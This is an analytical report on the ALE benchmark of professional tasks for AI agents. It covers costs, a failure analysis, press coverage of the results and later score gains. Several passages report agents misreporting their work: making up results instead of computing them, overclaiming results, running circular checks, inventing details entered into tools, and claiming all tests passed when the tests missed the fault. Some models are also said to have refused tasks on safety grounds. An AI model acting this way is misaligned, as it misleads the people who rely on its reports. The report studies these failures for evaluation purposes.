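An agent's cost had little relation to its score. Fable 5 cost more than seven times as much as GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw and completed about as many tasks. Composer 2.5, from the company behind Cursor, matched Opus 4.7 in that harness at 20.4%, but cost $87 to Opus's $2,012. Fable 5's $2,402 was the highest cost among the 16 main agents. Sun and colleagues call it the highest of any agent, but in their separate comparison of models in OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $700 more and completed far fewer tasks.

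High bills had two causes, a high price per token and heavy token use. Fable 5 was expensive mainly because of its price. It used about 2.4 times as many tokens as Composer 2.5, but each token cost around 11 times as much on average. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 cost nearly the same per token in ALE-Claw, but Opus 4.7 had a higher bill because it used almost four times as many tokens, 1.37 billion against 351 million. It also completed fewer tasks.

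The harness can greatly affect cost even when it barely affects the score. GPT-5.5 used about 1.7 billion tokens in Codex, nearly five times as many as in ALE-Claw, and completed one or two more tasks. In the June talk, Sun and colleagues said that a well-designed light harness could cut costs by 41% with no meaningful loss of performance. The published totals roughly support this. With GPT-5.5, ALE-Claw cost 43% less than Codex and 32% less than OpenClaw.

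Running times are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 needed about 20 minutes per task in ALE-Claw and almost two and a half hours in Codex. Sun and colleagues attribute such differences to time limits, repeated attempts and how much each harness does in parallel. Some totals probably include a lot of waiting. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code took 289 hours on the 67 Near-Term tasks, an average of 4.3 hours each, yet only 4.5% of Claude Code's runs reached the five-hour limit.

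These costs exclude the virtual machines, the software licences and the staff who prepared the runs. They are also a poor guide to the cost of getting a job done in practice, because a user would have to check which tasks the agent had completed. If an agent fails three times in four, checking its work could easily cost more than running the model.

The published totals do not include the most expensive evaluation the team has mentioned. In the talk, Sun and colleagues said that "Claude Max", probably a Claude model at its maximum effort setting, had achieved the best absolute score they had recorded, at a cost of $4,000 for 100 tasks. That is $40 per task, about 19 times what GPT-5.5 cost in ALE-Claw.

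## Why agents failed the tasks

Sun and colleagues examined the runs of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, to find out why it failed. They concluded that it mainly lacked specialised professional knowledge, rather than the ability to carry out the work. But they traced only a quarter of the failures to this lack of knowledge, which supports their conclusion only weakly.

### How two language models sorted the failures

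The agent earned full credit on 13.2% of the 152 public tasks and fell short on about 130. Codex read the files from each failed run, including a log of the agent's actions and the grading program's output. It then wrote a short report on what the agent had done right and wrong, citing a specific entry in the files for each claim. To limit the cost, Sun and colleagues did not let Codex read the full transcript.

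GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then read each report and put the failure into one category. The analysis excludes runs that reached the time limit.

| Group | Category | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach (47%) | Wrong strategy | The agent broke an explicit instruction or chose the wrong method, for reasons other than ignorance of the field | 30% |
| | Stopped early | The agent gave up or left out required files | 17% |
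| Understanding (31%) | Domain knowledge | An expert in the field would have avoided the mistake | 25% |
| | Invented data | The agent made up results instead of computing them | 6% |
| Execution (22%) | Output format | The work had the wrong format, location or structure | 10% |
| | Implementation | The agent made an error in logic, calculation or data processing | 8% |
| | Graphical interface | The agent could not get the screen controls to work | 4% |

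These shares are rough. Sun and colleagues do not report that anyone checked the labels, whereas Wang and colleagues had people check a sample when they used a language model to sort benchmark tasks. GPT-4o was given only the reports, so it could not catch mistakes Codex had made in them. With about 130 failures, the difference between 30% and 25% is six or seven tasks, so changing a few labels could reverse which share is larger.

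Each failure also got only one label, although many had several causes. In the injection-moulding run, the agent estimated some figures that it should have taken from a finished simulation. GPT-4o could reasonably have labelled that as invented data, stopping early, or a gap in domain knowledge.

Some causes of failure have no category. One is a faulty grader, which *Veritas* found in 27 of the 82 ALE tasks it audited. If a grader rejected good work, the two language models would still have looked for a fault in what the agent did. Some of these cases may have been classified under output format, since a strict grader can reject a correct answer because of its form. Refusals have no category either, though Sun and colleagues said in the June talk that some Claude models had refused tasks on safety grounds and needed several retries.

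### Is domain knowledge the main bottleneck?

Sun and colleagues base their conclusion on the understanding and approach groups, which together account for 78% of the failures. But only the 25% in the domain-knowledge category directly supports it. Their definition of a wrong strategy excludes mistakes caused by ignorance of the field, and an agent can stop early on a task it understands.

The true share could be higher or lower. GPT-4o's test for missing knowledge was whether a domain expert would have avoided the mistake. A competent accountant would also avoid forgetting a file or adding up a column wrongly, so the test may count some carelessness as missing knowledge. But an agent that doesn't know the right method may pick a bad one or give up, and GPT-4o might then have attributed the failure to the strategy or the early stop. Missing knowledge would explain most of the failures only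 if it were the real cause of more than half of the approach group.

The scores in other harnesses are further evidence against the conclusion. Opus 4.7 completed 20.4% of the public tasks in Cursor, about 11 more tasks than in Claude Code. The model has the same knowledge in both harnesses, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Some of it may be luck, but the rest must come from how the harness sets up and manages the work.

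The figures do support the other half of the conclusion, that execution was the smaller problem. Most failures came from mistakes in deciding what to do or when to stop, and fewer came from mistakes in writing the code or producing the file. Better programming alone would therefore have prevented relatively few of these failures. A final check that the agent had followed every instruction and delivered every file might have prevented more.

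### Three failed runs

Sun and colleagues describe three more runs by the same agent in detail. They chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs show what the failures looked like but can't confirm the shares in the table.

**Chest X-rays (score 0.333).** The agent had to inspect nine X-rays in the medical image viewer MicroDicom and choose the better of two readers' boxes for each. It earned credit only if the chosen box also overlapped the reference box closely enough.

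The agent delivered all three required tables, with entries for all nine cases. However, there is evidence of detailed inspection for only a few images. For the later cases, it relied on box coordinates and rules of thumb.

Sun and colleagues don't break the score down. A score of one third could come from three correct cases out of nine, or one correct table out of three. If it was three cases, the agent got fewer right than the four or five expected on average from tossing a coin for each X-ray.

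**Green-screen composite (score 0).** The agent received a clip of a bird filmed against a green screen and a still picture of the intended result. It had to remove the green background in the video editor DaVinci Resolve and place the bird in front of the right sky to match the picture. The grader checks that the bird is intact and compares outlines in sample frames with the reference. An LLM judge must also confirm that the agent edited the clip instead of copying the original.

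The agent used the editor to export a video of a bird in front of a sky, but the composition did not match the picture. Sun and colleagues think the agent failed mainly because it misread the pictures, since it had managed to operate the software.

In a character animation task, the agent scored 0.4285. It had to give a 3D figure of a singer a skeleton with 19 named bones, then make the figure repeat the movements in a reference video. It delivered the editable Blender file and a preview video in which the figure moved, but the preview lasted about 4 seconds and the reference about 13.6. The agent had also made the movements smaller because larger ones distorted the figure's body.

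In each run, the agent delivered files of the right type with the wrong contents. Two of the failures needed little expertise to avoid, since nine X-rays clearly require nine inspections and a 4-second video does not cover 13.6 seconds of movement. Expertise matters more for the distorted body, because an experienced animator would probably have corrected how the surface follows the skeleton and kept the full movement.

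Weak vision may have contributed to the X-ray and green-screen results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google test of 544 questions that people find easy, found that even the models of late 2026 misread simple pictures. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a photo have no steam rising from them. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. An agent with this weakness might do badly on the X-rays even if it inspected every one.

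### Scripts in place of graphical software

Sun and colleagues also sorted the agents' tool requests by type, such as typed commands, file operations and desktop actions. Graphical software is the main intended tool in 34% of the public tasks, but desktop actions were a small share of the requests in most setups, and the agents mostly wrote scripts or typed commands instead. If anything, that share overstates the use of graphical software, because a single menu choice can take several clicks and screenshots.

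Sun and colleagues link agents' habit of improvising scripts to not knowing the professional program. That is plausible for some tasks, but agents may also prefer typed commands because they are much faster. A script can also be the better choice, as in the biology tasks that agents passed without opening the 3D brain viewer.

The count also can't show how often agents avoided the professional software altogether, because a script can control a graphical program. ALE's grader for the machining task runs PowerMill this way, and Blender accepts Python commands.

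Codex with GPT-5.5 did no worse on tasks that require a desktop, which suggests that avoiding the screen was not a major cause of failure. It completed 23.3% of the 105 command-line tasks and 24.0% of all 152 tasks. That implies it completed about 26% of the 47 desktop tasks, even though they include a larger share of the hardest tier.

The results for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code fit slightly better with the explanation that using scripts caused many of the failures. On the archived leaderboard that Sun and colleagues maintain with Snorkel AI, the agent scored 15.2% on the command-line tasks and 13.8% overall, which implies roughly 11% on the rest. The shortfall is only about two tasks, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

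### Scores by field

The domain scores are another test of the conclusion about knowledge. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both had their highest mean scores in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, and their lowest in education.

Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons: models are better at some fields than others, and their training includes far more tool use in fields close to programming. This explanation fits mathematics well, but it fits agriculture only if those tasks consist largely of data analysis. Missing expert knowledge is a doubtful explanation for the low score in education, because education isn't obviously more specialised than law.

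The low score in education may come from a few hard tasks. On the revised public set, Snorkel AI lists only two tasks in education and information, two in law and one in the social sciences, compared with 19 each in business, computing and medicine. The June set had different tasks, but if it also had few in education, one or two failures could account for most of the gap.

The ranking of models also changes from field to field. In the June talk, Sun and colleagues said that GPT-5.5 led in visual and media work and that Claude models had been weaker in the life sciences, which they attributed partly to safety refusals and partly to differences in ability.

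### How much depends on the model and how much on the harness

Sun and colleagues compared the range of full-pass rates across models on the same harness with the range across harnesses on the same model, to separate the effects of model and harness. Later results on the archived leaderboard allow the same comparison for newer models, although effort settings vary.

| Results | What stayed the same | What changed | Full-pass rates | Spread in points |
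|---|---|---|---|---|
| June paper | OpenClaw | Model | 4.3% to 21.1% | 16.8 |
| June paper | GPT-5.5 | Harness (five) | 19.1% to 24.0% | 4.9 |
| June paper | Claude Opus 4.7 | Harness (three) | 13.2% to 20.4% | 7.2 |
| Archived leaderboard | Claude Code | Model | 13.8% to 38.2% | 24.4 |
| Archived leaderboard | Kimi K3 | Harness (two) | 27.0% to 28.3% | 1.3 |
| Archived leaderboard | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Harness (two) | 27.0% to 29.6% | 2.6 |
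| Archived leaderboard | Seed 2.1 Pro | Harness (two) | 13.1% to 19.5% | 6.4 |

The ratio of about three to one in June depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared. The OpenClaw runs include both leading models and much weaker ones such as Grok 4.3, while the harnesses are all fairly good. The five strongest models in OpenClaw have rates from 14.1% to 21.1%, a spread of 7.0 points. For someone choosing among the leading models in June, the harness could matter about as much as the model.

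The June comparison of harnesses also leaves out GPT-5.4. Its scores in OpenClaw and Codex differed by more than 13 points, possibly because of a technical fault.

The later results are clearer evidence that the model matters more than the harness. Claude Opus 5.5 completed nearly three times as many tasks as Opus 4.7 in the same harness, Claude Code, while moving Kimi K3 or MiniMax M3.1 Flash to another harness made little difference to their results. However, the harness comparisons cover only two harnesses per model, which tends to keep the measured differences small. Claude Code may also have improved between the two Opus runs.

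Sun and colleagues treat the model's strong effect on scores as further support for their conclusion about knowledge. However, a newer model may also follow instructions more closely, see pictures more clearly and work for longer before it stops. Any of these would raise its score, so the effect doesn't show which one matters most.

### Failures of newer models

Studies of failures on other tests, several of them with newer models, suggest that agents still often leave work unfinished or check it poorly. None of these studies uses ALE's tasks or categories, so their percentages can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.7. The problems aren't new. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, found that rising scores often hide failures that recur across unrelated tests.

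*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, on 100 research tasks each. One run could show several kinds of failure. Four of the most common were these:

- In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent was aware of an error but did not correct it.
- In 78.1%, it claimed more than its results supported.
- In 77.5%, its conclusions did not match its method.
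- In 69.0%, its validation was circular, so the check could not provide independent support for the result.

More knowledge of the field would not have helped with an error the agent had already noticed. However, these figures show how often each problem appeared, not how often it caused the task to fail.

Unfinished work was also the most common failure in *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents on tools provided by live online services. A program sorted the requirements that agents failed to meet in 54,000 runs. In 49% of cases the agent had not gathered all the values or evidence the task needed, in 32% it never used a required tool, and in 18% it invented the details it entered into a tool. The models that most often failed to gather everything also had the lowest scores. The 49% isn't directly comparable with the 17% of ALE failures labelled as stopping early, because it includes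 results that were missing for any reason, even if the agent didn't understand what it needed.

Agents often check their work but run the wrong checks. The data company Turing studied failures on Terminal-Bench 3, a later version of the command-line test. In 22.1% of them, the agent delivered well-formed work that missed a numerical target stated in the task. Agents had checked and confidently approved 77% of this faulty work. All 462 failures come from seven tasks, so a different choice of tasks could change the share considerably.

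In another of Turing's examples, the agent worked on a database that keeps several copies of its data. An entry that a user had deleted came back because one copy had missed the deletion. The agent reported that all 14 of its tests had passed, but none of them covered that case.

The best case that agents fail because they misunderstand tasks comes from *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026), a post by the data company Toloka. Toloka ran 18 models on about 1,000 private business tasks, for a total of more than 75,000 runs, and the best model reliably finished about half of the tasks. De la Gueronniere argues that the models misunderstand the other tasks, because the failures are consistent, many models share them, and the models do not notice them.

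Stable failures are evidence against simple carelessness, which would vary more between attempts. But an unclear instruction or a faulty grader would also make many models fail the same task every time. To tell these explanations apart, on both ALE and Toloka's test, experts would have to check whether the instructions and reference answers are sound for the tasks that every agent fails.

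## How the press reported the results, June and July 2026

Most press stories about ALE reported the best agent's June score correctly or nearly correctly. Their main mistake was treating the score as a share of all 1,490 tasks, when it covered only the public ones. The July stories also presented it as current after a newer agent had beaten it. Several of the errors began in the ALE team's own publicity.

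### The launch and the June stories

In its launch post, Snorkel AI cited forecasts that AI agents would outperform people at almost all jobs by 2026 or 2027, and called the test's results "a reality check". But the main reason the paper gives for building the test is that high benchmark scores had brought little economic change. Several outlets built their coverage around the forecasts, which made a better news story.

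The first big story was *Surprise upset* (Franzen, 2026), published by the technology site VentureBeat on 10 June. It reported that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Fable 5 on a "brutal" new benchmark. "Upset" was too strong a word for a lead of about three tasks out of 152, which could easily be due to chance. The rest of the story was largely accurate. It correctly described the 55 categories as sub-domains, and reported that code did over 90% of the grading and that some advanced agents had scored 0.0% on the hardest tier.

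Four days later, *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web, gave the opposite impression. It said Fable 5 had led GPT-5.5 on "every major AI benchmark" before a US export control order took Fable 5 offline. On ALE, however, GPT-5.5 was narrowly ahead.

In *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*, the Chinese AI outlet Machine Heart tried to explain the contrast between that score and the model's first place on Agent Arena, a ranking based on a very large number of users' tasks, such as web research and making slides. The zero is correct, but it is weak evidence about Fable 5 in particular, because GPT-5.5 in Codex also scored zero on that tier.

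Two other June stories were about AI's limits in general. On 13 June, the Russian security site SecurityLab published Antipov (2026), *Учёные создали тест из 1490 рабочих задач для ИИ*. Its headline said that the industry's leaders had managed only a quarter of a 1,490-task test. According to its summary, automation had stumbled on "simple everyday tasks" (in translation), which ALE's admission rules exclude.

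Berkeley's student newspaper, the Daily Californian, also covered the test, in a report quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026). It correctly reported scores of 24% for GPT-5.5, 22% for Fable 5, and less than 16% for the Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models. But it defined the pass rate as the share of runs in which an agent gets a perfect score "across all tasks", a definition under which every agent would have scored zero.

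### The second wave in July

Coverage picked up again about a month later. On 20 July, The College Fix, a US news site about higher education, published *‘Far from human level’*, which combined the June results with an interview with Yiyou Sun. The Israeli news site ynet followed the next day with *מפחדים לאבד את העבודה ל-AI?* (2026). In translation, its full headline is a question about whether readers are afraid of losing their jobs to AI, followed by a claim that the study "will actually reassure you".

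Two more stories appeared on 24 July. In *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), PYMNTS, a news site about payments and business finance, advised companies that were considering using agents. In *L'IA échoue à 76 % des tâches professionnelles* (2026), Breizh-Info, a news site in Brittany, contrasted the 76% failure rate with 1,600 billion in AI investment, presenting the result as a story about wasted money.

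The July stories probably had at least two separate origins. ynet named the same three models and three fields (finance, law and manufacturing) as The College Fix and made the same point about agents' lack of practical experience, so it either drew on that story or used the same source. PYMNTS quoted an interview Sun gave to another site, FrontierNews.ai, and used an older set of scores.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July is less likely to have prompted the coverage, because neither The College Fix nor PYMNTS mentioned the model, even though OpenAI used ALE to promote it.

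The table compares the figures in the main stories.

| Date | Outlet | Best agent's full-pass rate | Hardest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | VentureBeat | 24.0% | As low as 0.0% for some agents |
| 20 July | The College Fix | 24% | Both 2.6% on average and 0% for every agent |
| 21 July | ynet | 24% | 0% for every model |
| 24 July | PYMNTS | 26.2% | 2.6% on average, 8.6% for Codex |

### "1,500 tasks" and "55 occupations"

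PYMNTS gave the number of assignments as 1,490 and wrote that Codex had completed 26.2% "of all the assignments", which would be about 390 tasks. Codex had completed about 40, because the score covers only the public set. ynet and Breizh-Info likewise said the researchers had tested the models on 1,500 tasks or more. The team had run only one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, on the full pool, and none of these stories was about that result.

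The mistake is easy to make because the team's announcements tended to give the size of the whole collection alongside a score from a tenth of it. In its 15 July newsletter, Berkeley RDI did state how many tasks GPT-5.6 was scored on, but readers would have to know that the "152-task ALE-V1 overall split" was not the full benchmark.

The phrase "55 occupations" also came from the team, and The College Fix took it from their description of the test. PYMNTS changed it to "55 industries". Both phrases are wrong, because 55 is the number of subdomains in ALE.

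The College Fix and ynet also called the leading system "ChatGPT-5.5". ChatGPT is OpenAI's consumer product, but the team tested the model GPT-5.5 in several harnesses. Someone trying the same work in an ordinary chat window would be using a different agent from the one that scored 24%.

### Was the best score below 25%?

The College Fix's "below 25%" and ynet's statement that no model had passed even a quarter of the tasks are correct for the final June results, but both were out of date when published. On 15 July, five days before the first of these stories, Berkeley RDI had reported a full-pass rate of 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

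The reporters had some excuse, because the same newsletter also said, in a passage comparing ALE with other tests, that "the best agent passes just 25.2%". That figure was probably left over from an earlier set of results. The newsletter therefore gave two different figures for the record, neither below 25%.

Given the margin of error on 152 tasks, 24% and 26% are practically the same result, so it didn't matter much which side of a quarter the score fell on. Reporters could have written "about a quarter in June", which would have been accurate and would have let readers know that the number was likely to change.

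PYMNTS reported an even older figure, 26.2%, from the first version of the paper, dated 5 June. VentureBeat was already reporting the revised 24.0% on 10 June. The two-point difference is unimportant, but the first version also had very different results for the hardest tasks.

### 2.6% or 0% on the hardest tasks

The College Fix gave two success rates that cannot both be true of the same set of results, and did not explain the difference. Its summary gave an average of 2.6%, while the article quoted the team as saying that "every frontier agent we tested, including Fable 5" had scored 0%.

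The figures in PYMNTS help explain the 2.6%. In the first version of the paper, Codex passed 8.6% of the hardest tier and another agent passed 2.9%. Those percentages match three tasks and one task out of 35, so the tier probably had 35 tasks then, compared with 38 later. The 2.6% was therefore an average across agents, not a mislabelled top score.

The easiest tier also changed, from 59 tasks to 67. Codex completed 42.4% of the first set and 38.1% of the second, which is about 25 tasks both times, so its lower score may come mostly from the larger task list. On the hardest tier, Codex went from about three completed tasks to none. The team may have moved those tasks to an easier tier once an agent had passed them, or Codex may have done worse on the second run.

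In the later results, the average on the hardest tier is about 0.7%. Snorkel AI gave it as "below 1%" on 30 June, more than three weeks before PYMNTS printed 2.6%. ynet wrongly said that every model had scored zero. Codex and Fable 5 scored zero, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed one of the 38 tasks in at least one harness.

For most readers, all these numbers mean that agents almost never finished the hardest tasks in June. The stories would have been more informative if they had mentioned that the team chose those tasks partly because agents failed them.

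PYMNTS also reported that, according to the researchers, spending more money and computing power does not reliably make agents better at this kind of work. Its example was an attempt that used "enormous computing resources", cost $630 and still succeeded only 2.9% of the time. That example is weak evidence. If the $630 paid for all 35 tasks, it comes to $18 per task, which is very little for work that takes a professional hours or weeks. In the June results, expensive agents did often do no better than cheap ones. But to find out whether extra spending helps, the team would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with a small budget and a large one.

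### "Far from human level"

The College Fix took its headline from Sun and colleagues' statement that, on the hardest tasks, agents are "still far from human-level performance". They report no test in which professionals attempted the tasks with the same instructions, time limit and grading program as the agents, so human-level performance on ALE has not been measured.

The statement is probably still true of the hardest tier. Most of the tasks come from projects that an expert had already completed, so at least one person could do the work. Codex's mean score on the tier was 11.2 out of 100, and qualified professionals would probably score higher.

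It is much less clear how large the gap is and how far it extends beyond the hardest tier. The experts who supplied the projects had as long as they needed, could ask colleagues for help, and were not working to pass a grading program. Another professional working from the written instructions might misread an ambiguous one or deliver good work in a form the program rejects. *Veritas* found faulty grading in about a third of the ALE tasks it audited, so even excellent professionals would probably score below 100%.

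Agents have five hours per task, which also makes it harder to compare them with people. An agent can read hundreds of pages in minutes, while a skilled person who needs three days to do the job would fail under that limit. A human score with a five-hour limit might therefore be quite low, and would mostly show that people work slowly. A human score without a limit would be more useful to an employer who wants to know whether an agent can take over the work, provided the testers also recorded how long each person took.

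A human baseline would be expensive, because no one person could attempt tasks in 55 subdomains. If a task takes a professional eight hours on average, at $100 an hour, one attempt at each of the 152 public tasks would cost about $120,000, more than 200 times the cost of running GPT-5.5 in Codex. Two attempts per task, which would show how much professionals differ, would double that cost. A random sample of 30 tasks would cost about $24,000 and would at least show whether a typical professional scores nearer 60% or 95%.

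GDPval's graders compare each piece of AI work directly with a professional's, so its scores can support claims about human-level performance, at least on its own tasks. ALE's scores so far show only how often agents meet the graders' requirements and which agents do so more often.

### Does the study reassure workers or warn companies?

ynet's reassuring headline goes further than the study's own author did. Sun told The College Fix that it was "still too early" to draw conclusions about the rate of progress, and expected many of the current limitations to shrink substantially as developers work on them. Sun also expected jobs made up of routine, well-defined procedures to be disrupted first, even while pass rates remain low. A worker with a job like that would have little reason to feel reassured.

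PYMNTS exaggerated the forecast that ALE was meant to test. Sun had spoken of predictions that agents would "surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027". PYMNTS reported this as a prediction that agents would replace human workers in most knowledge jobs, and wrote in the article's online description that agents "were supposed to be taking over jobs by now". Outperforming workers is different from replacing them, and in July 2026 the forecast period still had 17 months left. The results did show that the forecast had not yet come true.

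PYMNTS advises businesses to use agents for "narrower, well-defined tasks" and to keep people on open-ended projects that need judgement. ALE provides little evidence for this advice, though it may well be sensible. The test's rules exclude narrow tasks, so there are none to compare with the long ones, and it has few open-ended tasks because a grader must be able to check the results. The tasks that agents failed in June were mostly long and well defined. The scores also do not support the article's subheading that agents "handle simpler tasks well", because the best agent failed more than half of the tasks even on the easiest tier.

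PYMNTS's own surveys of finance chiefs gave better support for its advice. About 7% of those in the US had agents in daily use, mostly for structured, repetitive work with clear rules, and another 5% were testing them. Those figures measure adoption, though, not how well the agents perform.

The stories also left out partial credit. PYMNTS wrote that there was "no partial credit for a good try", which is true of the full-pass rate, but the test's mean score does count partial credit. Codex's overall mean score was 42.8 in June, which means many of its failed attempts included a fair amount of correct work. That work could matter as much as the failure rate to a company whose staff can check and finish it.

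The coverage got the general picture right. Agents that did very well on older benchmarks failed most of a broader set of professional tasks, and almost all of the hardest ones. ynet made this comparison explicitly, using MMLU and short programming problems. The comparison was probably the most useful thing a general reader could take from the results.

### Reactions from the companies and from other researchers

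OpenAI and Anthropic did not reply when The College Fix asked for their response to the study. According to Berkeley RDI, OpenAI had already used ALE as the main outside benchmark in its 9 July announcement of GPT-5.6. Less than five weeks earlier, the test had served as a reason to doubt AI companies' promises. A score of 30.6% can support both uses, because it is a clear improvement but still means failing more than two-thirds of the tasks.

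In the interview, Sun also came close to revising the paper's explanation that agents fail because they lack specialised knowledge. Sun told The College Fix that the models lack practical experience of "execution-heavy workflows", and that they struggle to choose how to do a task and to change methods when something goes wrong. Sun's explanation fits the published failure analysis better, because that analysis found that a wrong strategy was a more common cause of failure than missing domain knowledge.

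Peyton Hornberger, a spokesperson for the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told The College Fix that AI may not be able to replace people completely yet, but that the technology is heading towards "a fully automated workforce". Hornberger also asked for independent testing, saying that policymakers find it hard to judge the results companies report about their own models without a standard benchmark. ALE partly meets that request, because a university group wrote the tests and approved outsiders can rerun the public ones.

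The most direct criticism of the test's design came later, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it was a mistake to choose fields for ALE and GDPval by their place in the economy or in the government's list of occupations. They point out that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks are not worth the price of a leading model. They would focus on the fields where the best models matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and leaves out government and real estate.

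That is a good argument for anyone who wants to track the most advanced models, although Kan and colleagues have a competing product to promote. It is a weaker objection to ALE, which was meant to test a claim about almost all jobs. A benchmark limited to the fields where AI is most valuable could not test that claim, because agents might do very well in those 11 fields and still fail at most other work.

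## Higher scores and a revised test, July to December 2026

The best full-pass rate on ALE rose from 24.0% in June 2026 to 47.5% by early December. Agents improved a good deal, but the two figures come from different task sets. In the autumn, a revised public set of 122 tasks (v1.1) replaced the original (v1), and several agents scored higher on it with the same model.

| Date (2026) | Task set | Leading agent | Full-pass rate | Mean score |
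|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | v1 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% | 42.8 |
| July | v1 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 30.6% | 53.6 |
| September | v1 | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 34.2% | 59.3 |
| Autumn | v1 | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% | 63.2 |
| Late November | v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw | 45.9% | 77.4 |
| Early December | v1.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 47.5% | not given |

Berkeley RDI announced the July score, and Sun and colleagues list the next two on the archived v1 leaderboard. That leaderboard gives the number of tasks as 147, but its percentages fit a total of 152. For example, Opus 5.5's score of 38.2% matches 58 tasks out of 152, but no whole number of tasks out of 147 rounds to 38.2%.

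In late November, Snorkel AI ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on v1.1, with 56 of the 122 tasks completed. Opus 5.5 had completed 53, as had Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GPT-6 Astra had completed 52. The standard error at these scores is about 4.5 percentage points, or five to six tasks, so these results don't show which of the four is best.

The same caution applies to the newest scores. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 58 of 122 tasks (47.5%), ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7% (57 tasks). Fable 5.2's percentage does not match a whole number of tasks. It may be an average of several runs, or the testers may have left some tasks out.

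### Older agents also scored higher

Some of the agents from June score higher on the archived leaderboard than in the paper, although their models and harnesses have the same names.

| Agent | June paper | Archived leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.0% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 21.1% | 21.7% |
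| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | 23.0% | 23.0% |

Five agents, including the two in the table that rose by 0.6 points, each gained one task. For the three whose June tier scores are available, the extra task was in Near-Term, the easiest tier. This may be because the team corrected the grading of a single task that all five had done properly.

Opus 4.8's gain, from 24 completed tasks to 41, is far too big for that and exceeds the gain from any new OpenAI model. A higher effort setting, a newer version of Claude Code or the repair of a technical fault could each explain part of it, but the leaderboard doesn't list the effort setting for this run. GPT-5.5's later score of 26.6% in Codex also makes progress since June look smaller, because Opus 5.5 leads it on v1 by about 12 points instead of 14.

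Fable 5's safety rules cause it to refuse some questions, and Anthropic lets testers pass those to Opus 4.8, which can raise Fable 5's scores considerably. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science questions with the replacement answers, but 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The effect on ALE seems to have been small, because Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks that it answered itself. However, Sun and colleagues warn that Anthropic may have served a weaker variant of the model during their tests, so its ALE scores may be too low.

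### Progress on the hardest tasks

In June, no agent completed more than one of the 38 tasks in the Last-Exam tier. Opus 5.5 has since completed six. The table compares the June leader with the two best agents on v1, with mean scores in brackets.

| Tier | GPT-5.5 in Codex, June | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 38.1% (64.7) | 52.2% (82.3) | 53.7% (83.9) |
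| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 22.7% (36.0) | 30.9% (51.8) | 32.7% (58.4) |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 0.0% (11.2) | 10.5% (27.4) | 15.8% (33.9) |

Opus 5.5 completed six of only 38 tasks, so its true success rate on work of this kind could be anywhere from about 7% to 30%. But the improvement doesn't depend on one agent's luck, since nine agents have now completed at least four of the tasks. One of them is GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI's cheapest line of models, which ran the whole tier for $7.

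Partial credit has also risen. Opus 5.5 averaged about 0.38 on the Full-Spectrum tasks it did not fully complete, more than twice what GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged on its own failures in June. In the hardest tier, Opus 5.5 averaged only about 0.21 on the tasks it failed, so most of those attempts were still far from the expert's result.

The largest gains came on tasks that need a desktop. On the archived leaderboard, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed 15% of the 105 command-line tasks and about 11% of the 47 desktop tasks. Opus 5.5 completed 34% of the command-line tasks and about 47% of the desktop tasks. For OpenAI's models in Codex, the command-line rate rose from 27% with GPT-5.5 to 33% with GPT-6 Astra, and the desktop rate rose from about 25% to 36%.

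Scores may have risen because the agents got better at using the screen. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes large improvements in computer use, including a rise from 77% to 93% on a test of finding the right spot on a screen. The agents may also have become better at controlling graphical programs with scripts. The scores alone don't show which method the agents used.

### What is in the revised task set

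The revised set still covers all 55 subdomains, now with an average of 2.2 tasks each. Business, computing and health have 19 tasks each, together almost half of the set. Snorkel AI gives no reason for the revision and doesn't list the tasks that the team dropped or repaired.

Version 1.1 looks more like a clean-up of the old set than the replacement of public tasks that the team plans to make every six months. Five of the eight sample tasks that Snorkel AI shows for v1.1 were also samples for v1, including the annual filing and the legal fees. Developers who had studied the v1 tasks would therefore have had an advantage on v1.1 too.

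*Veritas* found grading faults in ALE, so a clean-up would have been useful. The v1.1 samples include an option-pricing task, probably the one whose grader never checked when the holder should exercise the option. If so, the team kept the task, but it is unclear whether they repaired its grader.

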